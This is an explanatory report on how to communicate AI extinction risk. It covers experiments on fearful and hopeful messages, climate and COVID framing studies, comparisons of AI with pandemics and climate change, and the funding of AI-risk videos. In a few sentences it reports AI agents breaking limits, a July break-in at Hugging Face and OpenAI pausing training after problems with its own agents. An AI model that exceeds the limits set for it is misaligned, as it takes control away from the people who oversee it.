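For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student named Johanna tested fearful and hopeful articles about extinction risk from AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

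The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 percent of those who read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2 percent of those who read nothing. The share who chose 1 was a third as large as in the group that read nothing. The fearful article also led to the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

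The results for regulation were different. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them. According to an automated summary posted under her results, the hopeful article raised support more than the others, but that article's higher average could easily be due to chance.

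The hopeful article had this effect although it frightened people less. Johanna's analysis suggests that its readers were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible. Fear was still linked to greater support for regulation, but hope was linked to less support for a pause, perhaps because people who think that experts are already reducing the risk see less need to stop them.

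The fearful article and the hopeful one each also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. People who felt more fear or more hope tended to have stronger intentions. A video maker who only wants people to talk about the subject may therefore not need to choose between fear and hope.

The importance of faith in regulation fits Witte's model. But the model also suggests that a threat followed by a promising response should work best, and the mixed article does not appear to have performed best on any of the main outcomes.

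Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution. This was her first study of the kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. She had shared the submitted dissertation but not published it. Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that she used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences she found.

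Random assignment shows that the articles had an effect, but not that the emotions were responsible. Johanna inferred their role by comparing how people said they felt with what they supported. Someone who already wanted a pause might also have been quicker to feel afraid. The articles also gave different information, since only the hopeful one described safety efforts.

### Fear in health campaigns

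Researchers have tested fear appeals for decades, mostly on health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect (*d*) was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who received the more frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

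| Type of message or comparison | Average effect (*d*) | 95 percent range | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Text only | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
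| Pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Messages that assured people they could follow the advice, or that it would work, had about twice the effect of messages that did neither, a difference of 0.22. With about 300 people per group, the Oxford study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a slightly larger difference of 0.23 (2.8 × √(2/300)), so Johanna could have missed a real advantage of the mixed article over the fearful one.

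Messages without a statement about efficacy still had a positive effect on average. This counts against the strongest version of the theory, in which a threat without a remedy makes people do the opposite of what the message recommends. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired, and no support for several predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death.

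In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, however, high and moderate fear had about the same effect, though the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a modest difference in either direction. So a presenter who has already made viewers afraid of losing control of AI may gain nothing by adding that everyone they love will die.

How personal the danger seems may matter more than how severe it is. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour (95 percent range −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the risk to the audience did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). Extinction is the most severe harm, but many viewers may not believe it could happen to them.

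These comparisons have limits. Each study assigned people to messages at random, but researchers did not assign efficacy statements to studies at random. Those who included one may also have recommended easier actions. Researchers checked whether the message had frightened people in only 71 of the samples. Just 13 samples concerned the environment or society, where the average effect was 0.24.

Other researchers think the case for fear is much weaker. *Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterwards. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy made a difference only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

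The dispute continued five years later, when Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that the evidence does not show that fear appeals have positive effects. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, so both sides were partly defending their own reviews.

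The two sides may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour. Fear without a remedy could plausibly change what people think without changing what they do. Six studies are too few to settle the matter, but neither side's results are a reason to leave efficacy out.

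### Climate change and COVID-19

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared a "doom and gloom" message about climate change with ten other approaches. The study randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 approaches or to read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The "doom and gloom" message told readers that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears, melting glaciers and rising seas had barely begun to grasp the possible terrors.

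The gloomy message increased willingness to share a climate fact on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. But it reduced tree planting. Participants could earn up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, and those who read the gloomy text completed fewer pages than the comparison group. The message also lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a scale of 0 to 100.

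Vlasceanu and colleagues offer two main explanations for the drop in tree planting. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have wanted to finish the survey. Or planting a tree may have seemed pointless after a long account of global disaster, which would be low response efficacy in Witte's model. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

Another of the 11 approaches was meant to increase efficacy directly by describing problems that people had solved together, such as the damage to the ozone layer, and campaigns by ordinary people that had changed climate policy. It raised belief in climate change even among sceptics, and support for climate policy among people who already had at least a moderate belief. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, although some of the others did after the researchers adjusted for time. Examples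 of success may therefore help people support a policy without getting them to work for it.

In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public forecast how the American participants would respond. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. Makers of AI videos should probably be cautious about their own intuitions of how viewers will respond.

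A later tournament of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested feedback about people's personal carbon footprints, which environmental agencies often encourage them to calculate. The feedback did not change behaviour, while some of the other strategies worked better. It may have failed because it told people they were part of the problem without giving them a convincing way to solve it.

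Researchers ran an even more international test during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between April and September 2020, Dorison, Lerner and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*, showed 15,929 people in 84 countries the same four recommendations:

- stay at home;
- avoid unnecessary shops;
- wear a mask;
- isolate after exposure to the virus.

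Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they could protect themselves and others by following this advice (*gain wording*). The rest read that they could endanger themselves and others by ignoring it (*loss wording*). Because both groups read the same advice, this comparison comes much closer than the AI and climate studies to isolating the effect of framing.

Loss wording raised average anxiety from 2.30 to 2.58 on a scale of 1 to 5 (*d* = 0.25). Intentions to follow the advice rose by 0.03 on a seven-point scale, attitudes to policy hardly changed, and the share who wanted more information fell by 1.2 percentage points, but these three differences were small and could be due to chance. The effect on anxiety was consistent across countries and across all the reasonable analyses the researchers identified.

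Timing partly explains the lack of effect on intentions. Participants' average intention to follow the advice was already 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for a better message to raise it. Policy attitudes had more room to change but barely did. Still, nobody knows whether loss wording would have had a greater effect in January 2020, when most people outside China had not yet begun to worry. Viewers who first hear about AI risk today may be more like those people than like the study's participants.

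The result also fits poorly with the extended parallel process model. Both versions gave people four clear steps that most of them could take, so the model predicts that the extra anxiety would lead to more action. A single sentence of loss wording may have been too weak a threat to matter in the middle of a pandemic.

Smaller COVID-19 studies are less consistent. Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo (2021), in *Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis*, asked 319 people to choose the messages they thought would work best. Participants favoured gain wording about health for encouraging self-care and loss wording for raising awareness of the risk. But people can misjudge what will persuade them, and the experiment by Dorison and colleagues in 84 countries tested the effects of the wording directly. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes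 the evidence on loss and gain wording as mixed. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* recommends gain wording because fear rarely changes behaviour for the better, but Dorison and colleagues' results support it mainly as a way to cause less anxiety.

### Which findings apply to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that success on one measure is a poor guide to success on another. The gloomy climate text made people more willing to share information but less willing to plant trees. In the Oxford study, the fearful article had the largest effect on support for a pause but no clear advantage on support for regulation. A channel that judges a frightening video by its shares could easily conclude that it worked, even if it made viewers less willing to do anything more demanding.

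The findings on efficacy are harder to apply to AI risk. Vaccination gives a person some protection whatever the neighbours do, and scientists can measure how well it works. Nobody can reduce their own exposure to a superintelligence. Emailing a politician may be easy, but it helps only if the politician supports a rule, the legislature passes it, companies obey it and the rule is good enough. A viewer therefore has much less reason to expect an email to prevent the harm than to expect a vaccine to protect them.

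Video makers could exaggerate what an email can do, but viewers may not believe them. ControlAI's staff think they are more likely to fail than to achieve a ban on superintelligence. A video that asked for help with the ban and admitted this would be honest but not very reassuring. Independent safety tests are a more achievable goal, and most Americans already support them. Video makers who want viewers to feel they can make a difference therefore have a reason to favour modest proposals, including ones that might do little to prevent extinction.

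OpenAI's decisions to pause training this year could help to show that slowing down is possible, contrary to the idea that nobody can stop an AI company from building more powerful systems. But OpenAI acted after problems with its own agents, so a video could not honestly present the pauses as proof that viewers' emails work.

The gloomy text's effect on climate sceptics may be a bigger problem for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners. Average belief in climate change in the 63 countries was 85.7 out of 100, while only about a quarter of the American voters polled in June thought extinction by AI likely. If gloomy messages put off people who doubt the danger, a video about extinction by AI could put off a much larger share of its audience than one about climate change. But the effect may be weaker for AI, because climate scepticism is often part of a political identity, which makes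 people defend it, and views on AI divide the parties less.

All these experiments probably underestimate how many people avoid a frightening message. Participants had a reason to finish the study, but most YouTube viewers leave before a video ends. Those viewers miss a hopeful ending, so a video maker who wants to offer a remedy should probably mention it early and return to it later.

Dorison and colleagues argue that anxiety is also a harm in itself. The increase they measured was small, and nobody knows how long it lasted. Still, millions of people watch the most popular AI videos. A small rise in anxiety among that many people could be worth accepting if viewers then do something useful, but it is harder to justify if the video gives them nothing to do.

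### What AI videos ask viewers to do

Videos about AI risk mostly ask viewers to contact a politician, join a campaign, learn more or consider a new career, and some ask for nothing at all. Almost anyone can learn more, but learning does not reduce the danger unless it leads to other action. Working in AI safety might help directly, but very few viewers could do it. Contacting a politician falls between these two, both in how many viewers could do it and in how directly it might help.

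The best-known result is still the 2,000 or more emails that viewers sent after the Siliconversations video. Its maker showed them how quickly they could send one, which gave them a great deal of self-efficacy. The video also asked for a single action, and in the 2015 meta-analysis, fear appeals that did so were more effective. Either feature could help explain the video's success, but nobody has tested whether either one mattered.

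The number of emails also doesn't show what politicians did after reading them. ControlAI can count the British politicians who support its campaign, but it won many of them over in private briefings and has not shown how much emails from viewers added. Until someone traces the emails' effect on politicians, video makers can call sending them easy but need to be more careful about calling it effective.

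ControlAI could test the importance of response efficacy on its own website. It could randomly show half of the visitors who arrive from a video an accurate sentence about what earlier emails achieved, then count how many in each half send an email. This would avoid comparing videos that have different audiences. But visitors who follow the link are already interested, so the result would not show how to persuade everyone else.

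What people hear after acting once may affect whether they act again. A viewer who emails a representative and gets only a standard reply has some reason to conclude that emailing does not work, and may ignore the next request. Channels that cover AI could report in later videos how many people wrote, which politicians answered and whether any changed their position, even when none did.

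## What the comparison with pandemics and climate change does

People who make videos about AI risk have few successes to show, so they often borrow examples from dangers viewers know better. Placing AI beside pandemics or climate change suggests how seriously viewers should take it. It also prompts them to compare the dangers, and some decide that AI does not belong with the others.

### Reactions to the 2023 statement

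On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety released the *Statement on AI Risk*, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with its wording. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, it estimated that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Many of those who agreed cannot have been very worried, since 68 percent of Americans said AI's negative effects worried them only a little or not at all in daily life.

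Most people aged 18 to 24 agreed, but they disagreed more often than any other age group. Age may help explain why, in separate surveys, Harvard undergraduates were much less likely than American voters to agree with the same statement. Kestin and Soares compared their own audience with both groups, and they warn that the surveys differed in population, timing and context.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Among the 342 who disagreed (about 31 percent of the sample), the most common reason, in 36 percent of comments, was that other priorities mattered more. About 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, 22 percent said it was not a threat yet, and only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction. The people who put other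 priorities first were therefore roughly one in nine of everyone asked (0.36 × 0.31 ≈ 0.11).

Many of these people objected to the comparison. One found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote that AI was a problem but not on the scale of a world crisis. Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but adds that people who reject the comparison may still want action on AI.

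The word "alongside" is part of the trouble, because a reader could take it to mean that AI matters exactly as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it deserves a place on a long list. Someone who wants strict safety tests for AI but fears nuclear war more would reject the statement on the first reading and accept it on the last. The 26 percent who disagreed in the original poll may therefore include some people who support most of what the signatories want.

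### The missing example

The people who put other priorities first often named climate change, although the statement does not mention it. Among those who disagreed, 43.3 percent of the younger half said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison and recommends repeating it with a larger sample.

Leaving climate change out may have prompted some of these comments. Suppose a 22-year-old thinks global warming is the greatest danger of her lifetime. She reads a sentence about global priorities that includes AI, which she considers speculative, and leaves out global warming. She may disagree with the sentence to object to the omission, even if she has nothing against work on AI safety.

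People who focus on extinction have a reason for leaving out climate change. 80,000 Hours explains in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* that it considers climate change enormously harmful but not very likely to cause extinction, though it could make other extinction threats worse. Much of the public sees this differently. When YouGov asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 34 percent chose climate change and 26 percent chose a pandemic, which the signatories did mention.

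Adding climate change to the statement would not necessarily have won more people over. Some conservatives might have disliked seeing it there, and some climate campaigners might have felt that listing it with AI made their cause look less urgent. Many young people care about climate change and would probably have brought it up whatever the examples were. Comments are not enough to tell whether adding it would have helped, because people do not always know why they hold an opinion and may invent a reason when asked. To find out, a researcher would have to show some people the statement with climate change in it and others the original.

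### Five differences between the dangers

The three dangers differ in several ways that matter to anyone who has to explain them.

| | Pandemics | Climate change | AI | What the comparison does for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed record | COVID-19, the 1918 influenza, many smaller outbreaks | Decades of measured warming | AI agents breaking limits, but no catastrophe | Mostly exposes a gap |
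| Agreement among experts | Strong agreement that there will be more | Near-unanimity that people are causing it | Wide disagreement about extinction | Exposes a gap |
| Known mechanism | Infection | Greenhouse gases trap heat | Partly shown in tests | Lends credibility to misuse, but little to loss of control |
| Identifiable cause | A pathogen, often of uncertain origin | Emissions from billions of people | A small number of companies | Makes AI look simpler |
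| Tested remedies | Vaccines, quarantine | Clean energy, carbon prices | Safety tests and limits, untried on superhuman systems | Exposes a gap |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues for taking AI seriously despite the lack of a historical record. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The example shows that a strange danger can be real, but it was chosen because the danger turned out to be real. In the 1940s, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and calculated that it would not. Viewers who hear only about viruses will overestimate how often strange dangers turn out to be real.

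A comparison with small outbreaks is more modest and easier to defend. SARS, a disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800. It died out, but it gave health officials good reason to prepare for something worse. An explainer could treat the July break-in at Hugging Face the same way, as a contained failure that reveals a weakness. We can't infer from either event how likely a much larger disaster is.

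The comparison helps explain how AI could cause harm in some scenarios but not others. Mentioning COVID-19 makes a story about an AI-designed pathogen much easier to believe. It doesn't support the claim that AI could escape human control, because a virus doesn't plan or try to outwit anybody. A video that moves quickly from engineered diseases to a machine takeover may convince viewers of the takeover by explaining only the diseases.

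It is relatively easy to identify who causes the danger from AI, because there are only a few main developers and a regulator could contact them quickly. Comparing AI with climate change can hide this by suggesting that everyone caused the problem. Nuclear weapons are a closer match in this respect, because only a few governments possess them.

Remedies are the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI. Researchers tried the first COVID-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before regulators approved them, but superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can run a trial on it. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, pointed to cooperation on nuclear weapons as a model for AI, and some critics reply that the two technologies are too different for nuclear policy to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this dispute and concludes that the critics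 overlook what researchers do with the comparison. For instance, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

A video that only lists AI beside nuclear war leaves viewers to guess how similar the two are, so video makers could also explain the differences. Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas someone who stole an AI model could copy it like any other file. Explaining this would show viewers why a treaty on AI would need a different kind of inspection.

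### Expert agreement and equal time

Climate researchers have spent years testing how people respond when they learn how many scientists agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that people were changing the climate. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points more than those of a comparison group. The researchers call the belief that scientists agree a *gateway belief*, because people who learn of the agreement tend to become more convinced of climate change and more worried about it, which makes them more supportive of action.

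*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 10,527 people. The message did much to correct their estimates of how far scientists agree (*d* = 0.47), but increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it by only 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

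An honest message of this kind about AI could not include a figure like 97 percent. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Hearing this would inform viewers who assumed that hardly any experts were worried and correct those who had heard that nearly all of them were.

Some advocates claim more agreement than their sources show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims a "broad consensus" in the field that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It then cites a survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. With that wording, most respondents put the chance below 10 percent.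 The claim may still be true, since someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could call the threat significant, but the 38 percent figure is poor evidence for it.

The 2023 statement has a similar weakness as evidence of agreement. It has hundreds of signatures, but nobody knows how many researchers read it and declined to sign. The 97 percent figure for climate change is persuasive because it is a share of a defined group.

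Advocates could answer that the experts who matter most do agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Climate science shows a similar pattern. In Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman's 2009 survey of earth scientists, 82 percent thought human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures, compared with 97 percent of the specialists who actively published on climate.

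The parallel is weaker than it looks, though. People mostly become climate scientists to study the atmosphere or the oceans, and accept human-caused warming because of what they find, whereas many people study AI safety because they were already worried. Knowing the arguments may make experts more concerned, but concern also leads people to learn the arguments, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

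Giving two opposing sides equal coverage caused a different problem in climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it. This practice, known as *false balance*, could easily have led readers to conclude that scientists were evenly split.

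Quoting one expert from each side can mislead readers even when they know how many experts hold each view. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told participants how many economists took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those participants saw less of a difference between questions on which economists nearly all agreed and questions on which they were divided, apparently because they gave the comments too much weight.

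Neither lesson applies to every claim about AI, because experts agree on some claims and not on others. OpenAI and outside investigators have both published accounts of the July break-in, so a presenter doesn't need a guest to deny that it happened. Experts do disagree about the chance that a future system will kill everyone, and a presenter who hid that would mislead viewers as badly as the newspapers did when they invented a disagreement about global warming. Koehler's result suggests that showing the spread of expert opinion on screen for a few seconds between two dramatic interviews isn't enough.

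Listing AI with climate change may also mislead viewers, even if every sentence is true. Viewers who know that scientists agree about warming could assume that scientists also agree about AI, and that doubting the danger of AI is like denying climate change. Nobody seems to have checked whether viewers draw this conclusion.

### Whether one danger takes worry away from another

Critics who complain that AI distracts from climate change often assume that people have a limited capacity for worry. The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that when people become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The hypothesis seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when some people became more doubtful about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such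 a trade-off between different dangers of AI, but that is only weak evidence about trade-offs between AI and climate change.

COVID-19 was an unusually good test because it was a new worry that arrived suddenly and almost everywhere. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into the lockdowns. Three of their four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness showed no clear change. The fourth, its perceived seriousness for the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents had even become slightly more certain that climate change was real.

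People talked about climate change much less during the pandemic without thinking it less serious. When Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change or COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. For the United Kingdom alone, 42 percent chose climate change and 43 percent chose COVID-19. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020.

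Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split between worry and attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, which followed people's worries, news coverage and tweets in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They conclude that attention may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is. Weber was one of the researchers, and the result counts against her own hypothesis. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* reports that people shared 80 percent less climate content on social media as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires in the United States.

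One British study, Beiser-McGrath's *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (2022), seems to contradict these results. It compared the answers that members of a large election panel gave in November 2019 and June 2020. Their preference for protecting the environment over economic growth fell by about a quarter of a point on a 0–10 scale. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

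Both effects are small, and differences between the survey questions explain much of the conflict with Evensen's results. Beiser-McGrath measured priority while Evensen measured seriousness, and a crisis can make an issue less of a priority without making it seem less serious. One of Beiser-McGrath's questions let people name only one most important issue, so anyone who switched to the pandemic had to drop the issue they had named before, even if they were just as worried about it. The other made people choose between the environment and the economy at a time when millions feared for their income.

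The evidence from other crises also varies. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of what worries young people, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts, but describes the overall evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed.

If even a pandemic hardly reduced concern about climate change, a ten-minute video about AI is unlikely to do so. It could more realistically draw attention away from other topics. A channel that releases two videos a month and makes one about superintelligence has one left for everything else, and viewers can share only so much. Concern about climate change may also be more likely to displace concern about AI than the reverse. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry, which would make it hard to displace. AI is a newer concern that few voters in Jain's poll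 treated as a priority, so the next emergency could easily displace it.

A message can still make issues compete for concern by telling people to choose between them. Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change*, tested an opinion article arguing that climate change would have to come second to economic recovery. The article made people less supportive of cutting emissions. A presenter who calls AI more urgent than climate change may have a similar effect. Saying that both need attention gives viewers no reason to care less about either.

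### An experiment on the comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested whether viewers react differently to an AI message when it is presented beside pandemics or climate change. The closest studies are about COVID-19 and climate change.

*Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 3,203 Americans to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them saw the same list of six research programmes, three for each danger, and ticked those they supported. On average, people asked about climate change supported more of the climate programmes than people asked about the virus (1.00 compared with 0.61) and fewer of the pandemic programmes (1.45 compared with 1.72).

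Bostrom and colleagues see some support here for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. But nobody answered questions on a neutral subject first, so thinking about the virus may have lowered support for climate research, or thinking about climate change may have raised it. People who supported more programmes for one danger also tended to support more for the other (*r* = 0.41), which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off.

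Kenward and Brick came closer to testing a comparison in *Even Conservative Voters Want the Environment to Be at the Heart...*, a study of attitudes to Britain's recovery from the pandemic. They presented 1,654 British adults with two political speeches. One linked COVID-19 to climate change and put the environment first in the economic recovery, and it appealed even to Conservative voters. But that speech combined a comparison with a policy, so people may have liked the policy whatever they thought of the comparison.

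A direct test for AI could use a 12-minute video in three parts of equal length. One part would be an AI segment that is identical for everyone. The other two would come from a small set of segments in the same style, and chance would decide which version each participant watched:

- AI with two harmless subjects, such as bees and bridges;
- AI with pandemics and bridges;
- AI with climate change and bees;
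- AI with pandemics and climate change.

Without the harmless segments, a video about AI alone would be shorter and its viewers less tired. The presenter should not say how the subjects are related, since the aim is to find out what viewers conclude from seeing them together.

Immediately afterwards and again a month later, the researchers would ask participants how credible the AI segment was, how concerned they were about each of the three dangers, and which policies they supported on each. They should also ask participants what share of experts they think are worried about AI. If that estimate rose only in the versions with climate change, the comparison would be giving viewers a false idea of how much experts agree about AI, even if it helped the message.

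The effects may well be small, as they were for messages about climate consensus. With 1,600 people per version, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two versions (2.8 × √(2/1,600) ≈ 0.10). If one in five participants did not return after a month, they would need to start with 8,000 in total. They should decide in advance to compare younger with older participants, because young people were the most likely to object that other priorities mattered more.

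If the comparison with pandemics made AI risk more credible and concern about climate change stayed the same, a series on global dangers could include AI with little worry about side effects. If AI risk seemed less credible beside climate change, particularly to young viewers, it would be better covered in its own video. A gain in credibility that disappeared within a month would matter little to a campaign that needs lasting support, but it might be enough for a video that asks viewers to send an email straight away.

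In a simpler study, researchers could show randomly chosen groups the original sentence from the 2023 statement, the same sentence with climate change added, or a version with no examples. It would take each participant less than a minute and would show whether the young people who disagreed were rejecting AI as a priority or objecting to the risks listed beside it.

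## Sponsors, platform incentives and trust

The messages people see on YouTube and TikTok depend largely on who pays creators and which videos the platforms recommend, whereas in an experiment researchers assign them. Foundations and campaign groups worried about AI have funded videos, fellowships and channels. AI companies and their political allies pay creators too, sometimes without telling viewers.

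### Foundations and campaign groups

The largest known payments went to Kurzgesagt, which has three contracts with Open Philanthropy totaling about €6.7 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

| Contract | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 over two years | Videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future; translations |
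| March 2022 | €2,658,344 | Short videos for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some on the same topics |
| After March 2022 | €1,600,000 | More videos on the same topics |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. Open Philanthropy counts the third contract as part of its work to build a community of people who reduce global catastrophic risks. None of the three descriptions mentions AI or names a video, so they don't show whether any of the money paid for Kurzgesagt's 2024 film about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy says it does not usually publish its contractor agreements, so it may have paid other creators without a public record. The other payments it has disclosed are much smaller than the Kurzgesagt total. *Kurzgesagt* links to a $2.32 million grant to Should We Studio for animated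 videos and a $50,000 contract with Gaëtan Selle for French videos about the long-term future.

Kurzgesagt described its finances in a 2023 video. Video Highlight's *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, an automated summary of that video, reports that over eight years the studio's shop brought in 40 percent of its revenue, Open Philanthropy 5 percent and organisations connected to Bill Gates about 3 percent. Kurzgesagt said it used Open Philanthropy's money only for specific projects, such as new channels in other languages, but Open Philanthropy describes a broader purpose that includes making new videos.

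The 5 percent is also an average over eight years, although the contracts began only near the end of that period. If Kurzgesagt had earned the same amount every year and received all of Open Philanthropy's money in the last two, the share then would have been 20 percent (5 × 8 ÷ 2). The real figure was probably lower because the studio was growing, but the average understates the funder's importance at the time.

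Kurzgesagt said that its contracts let sponsors suggest a broad topic, such as global health or climate change, but not influence the details or conclusions. If so, Open Philanthropy could not have changed what Kurzgesagt said about AI. But a funder that suggests topics can still affect how many videos cover humanity's future rather than other subjects, such as volcanoes.

It is also hard for viewers to match sponsors with videos. On its partnership page, *Let's create together!*, Kurzgesagt offers a credit to anyone who covers a video's production costs. The page lists the Red Cross as the partner on a film about a nuclear attack, and an EU research project as the partner on one about how Kurzgesagt simplifies science. It lists no partner for *The Last Human on Earth*, a film about humanity's long-term future, and includes Open Philanthropy among the partners without linking it to any video.

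ControlAI pays more directly to reach audiences. Besides the SciShow episode, it paid for another YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. AI safety groups have also approached Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI, and the hosts of Veritasium. The newspaper did not report what ControlAI paid or whether it could ask for script changes.

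The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* openly offers money to creators who already have an audience and want to raise awareness of AI risk, preferably as a regular part of their output. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about companies racing to replace people, AI incidents and losing control of advanced systems. Creators must disclose the institute's support in a way "appropriate for their platform". The institute had funded 30 projects by April and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A separate $250,000 grant for the institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) supports storytellers who cover AI safety in mass media.

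Fellowships pay for a creator's time rather than for a particular video. The eight-week Frame Fellowship in San Francisco covers flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production costs, according to the listing *The Frame Fellowship*. In return, at least 60 percent of what fellows publish during the programme must be about AI's effects on society. Both workplace automation and catastrophe count, so a fellow can meet this requirement without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the first fellows, posts mainly about work and jobs.

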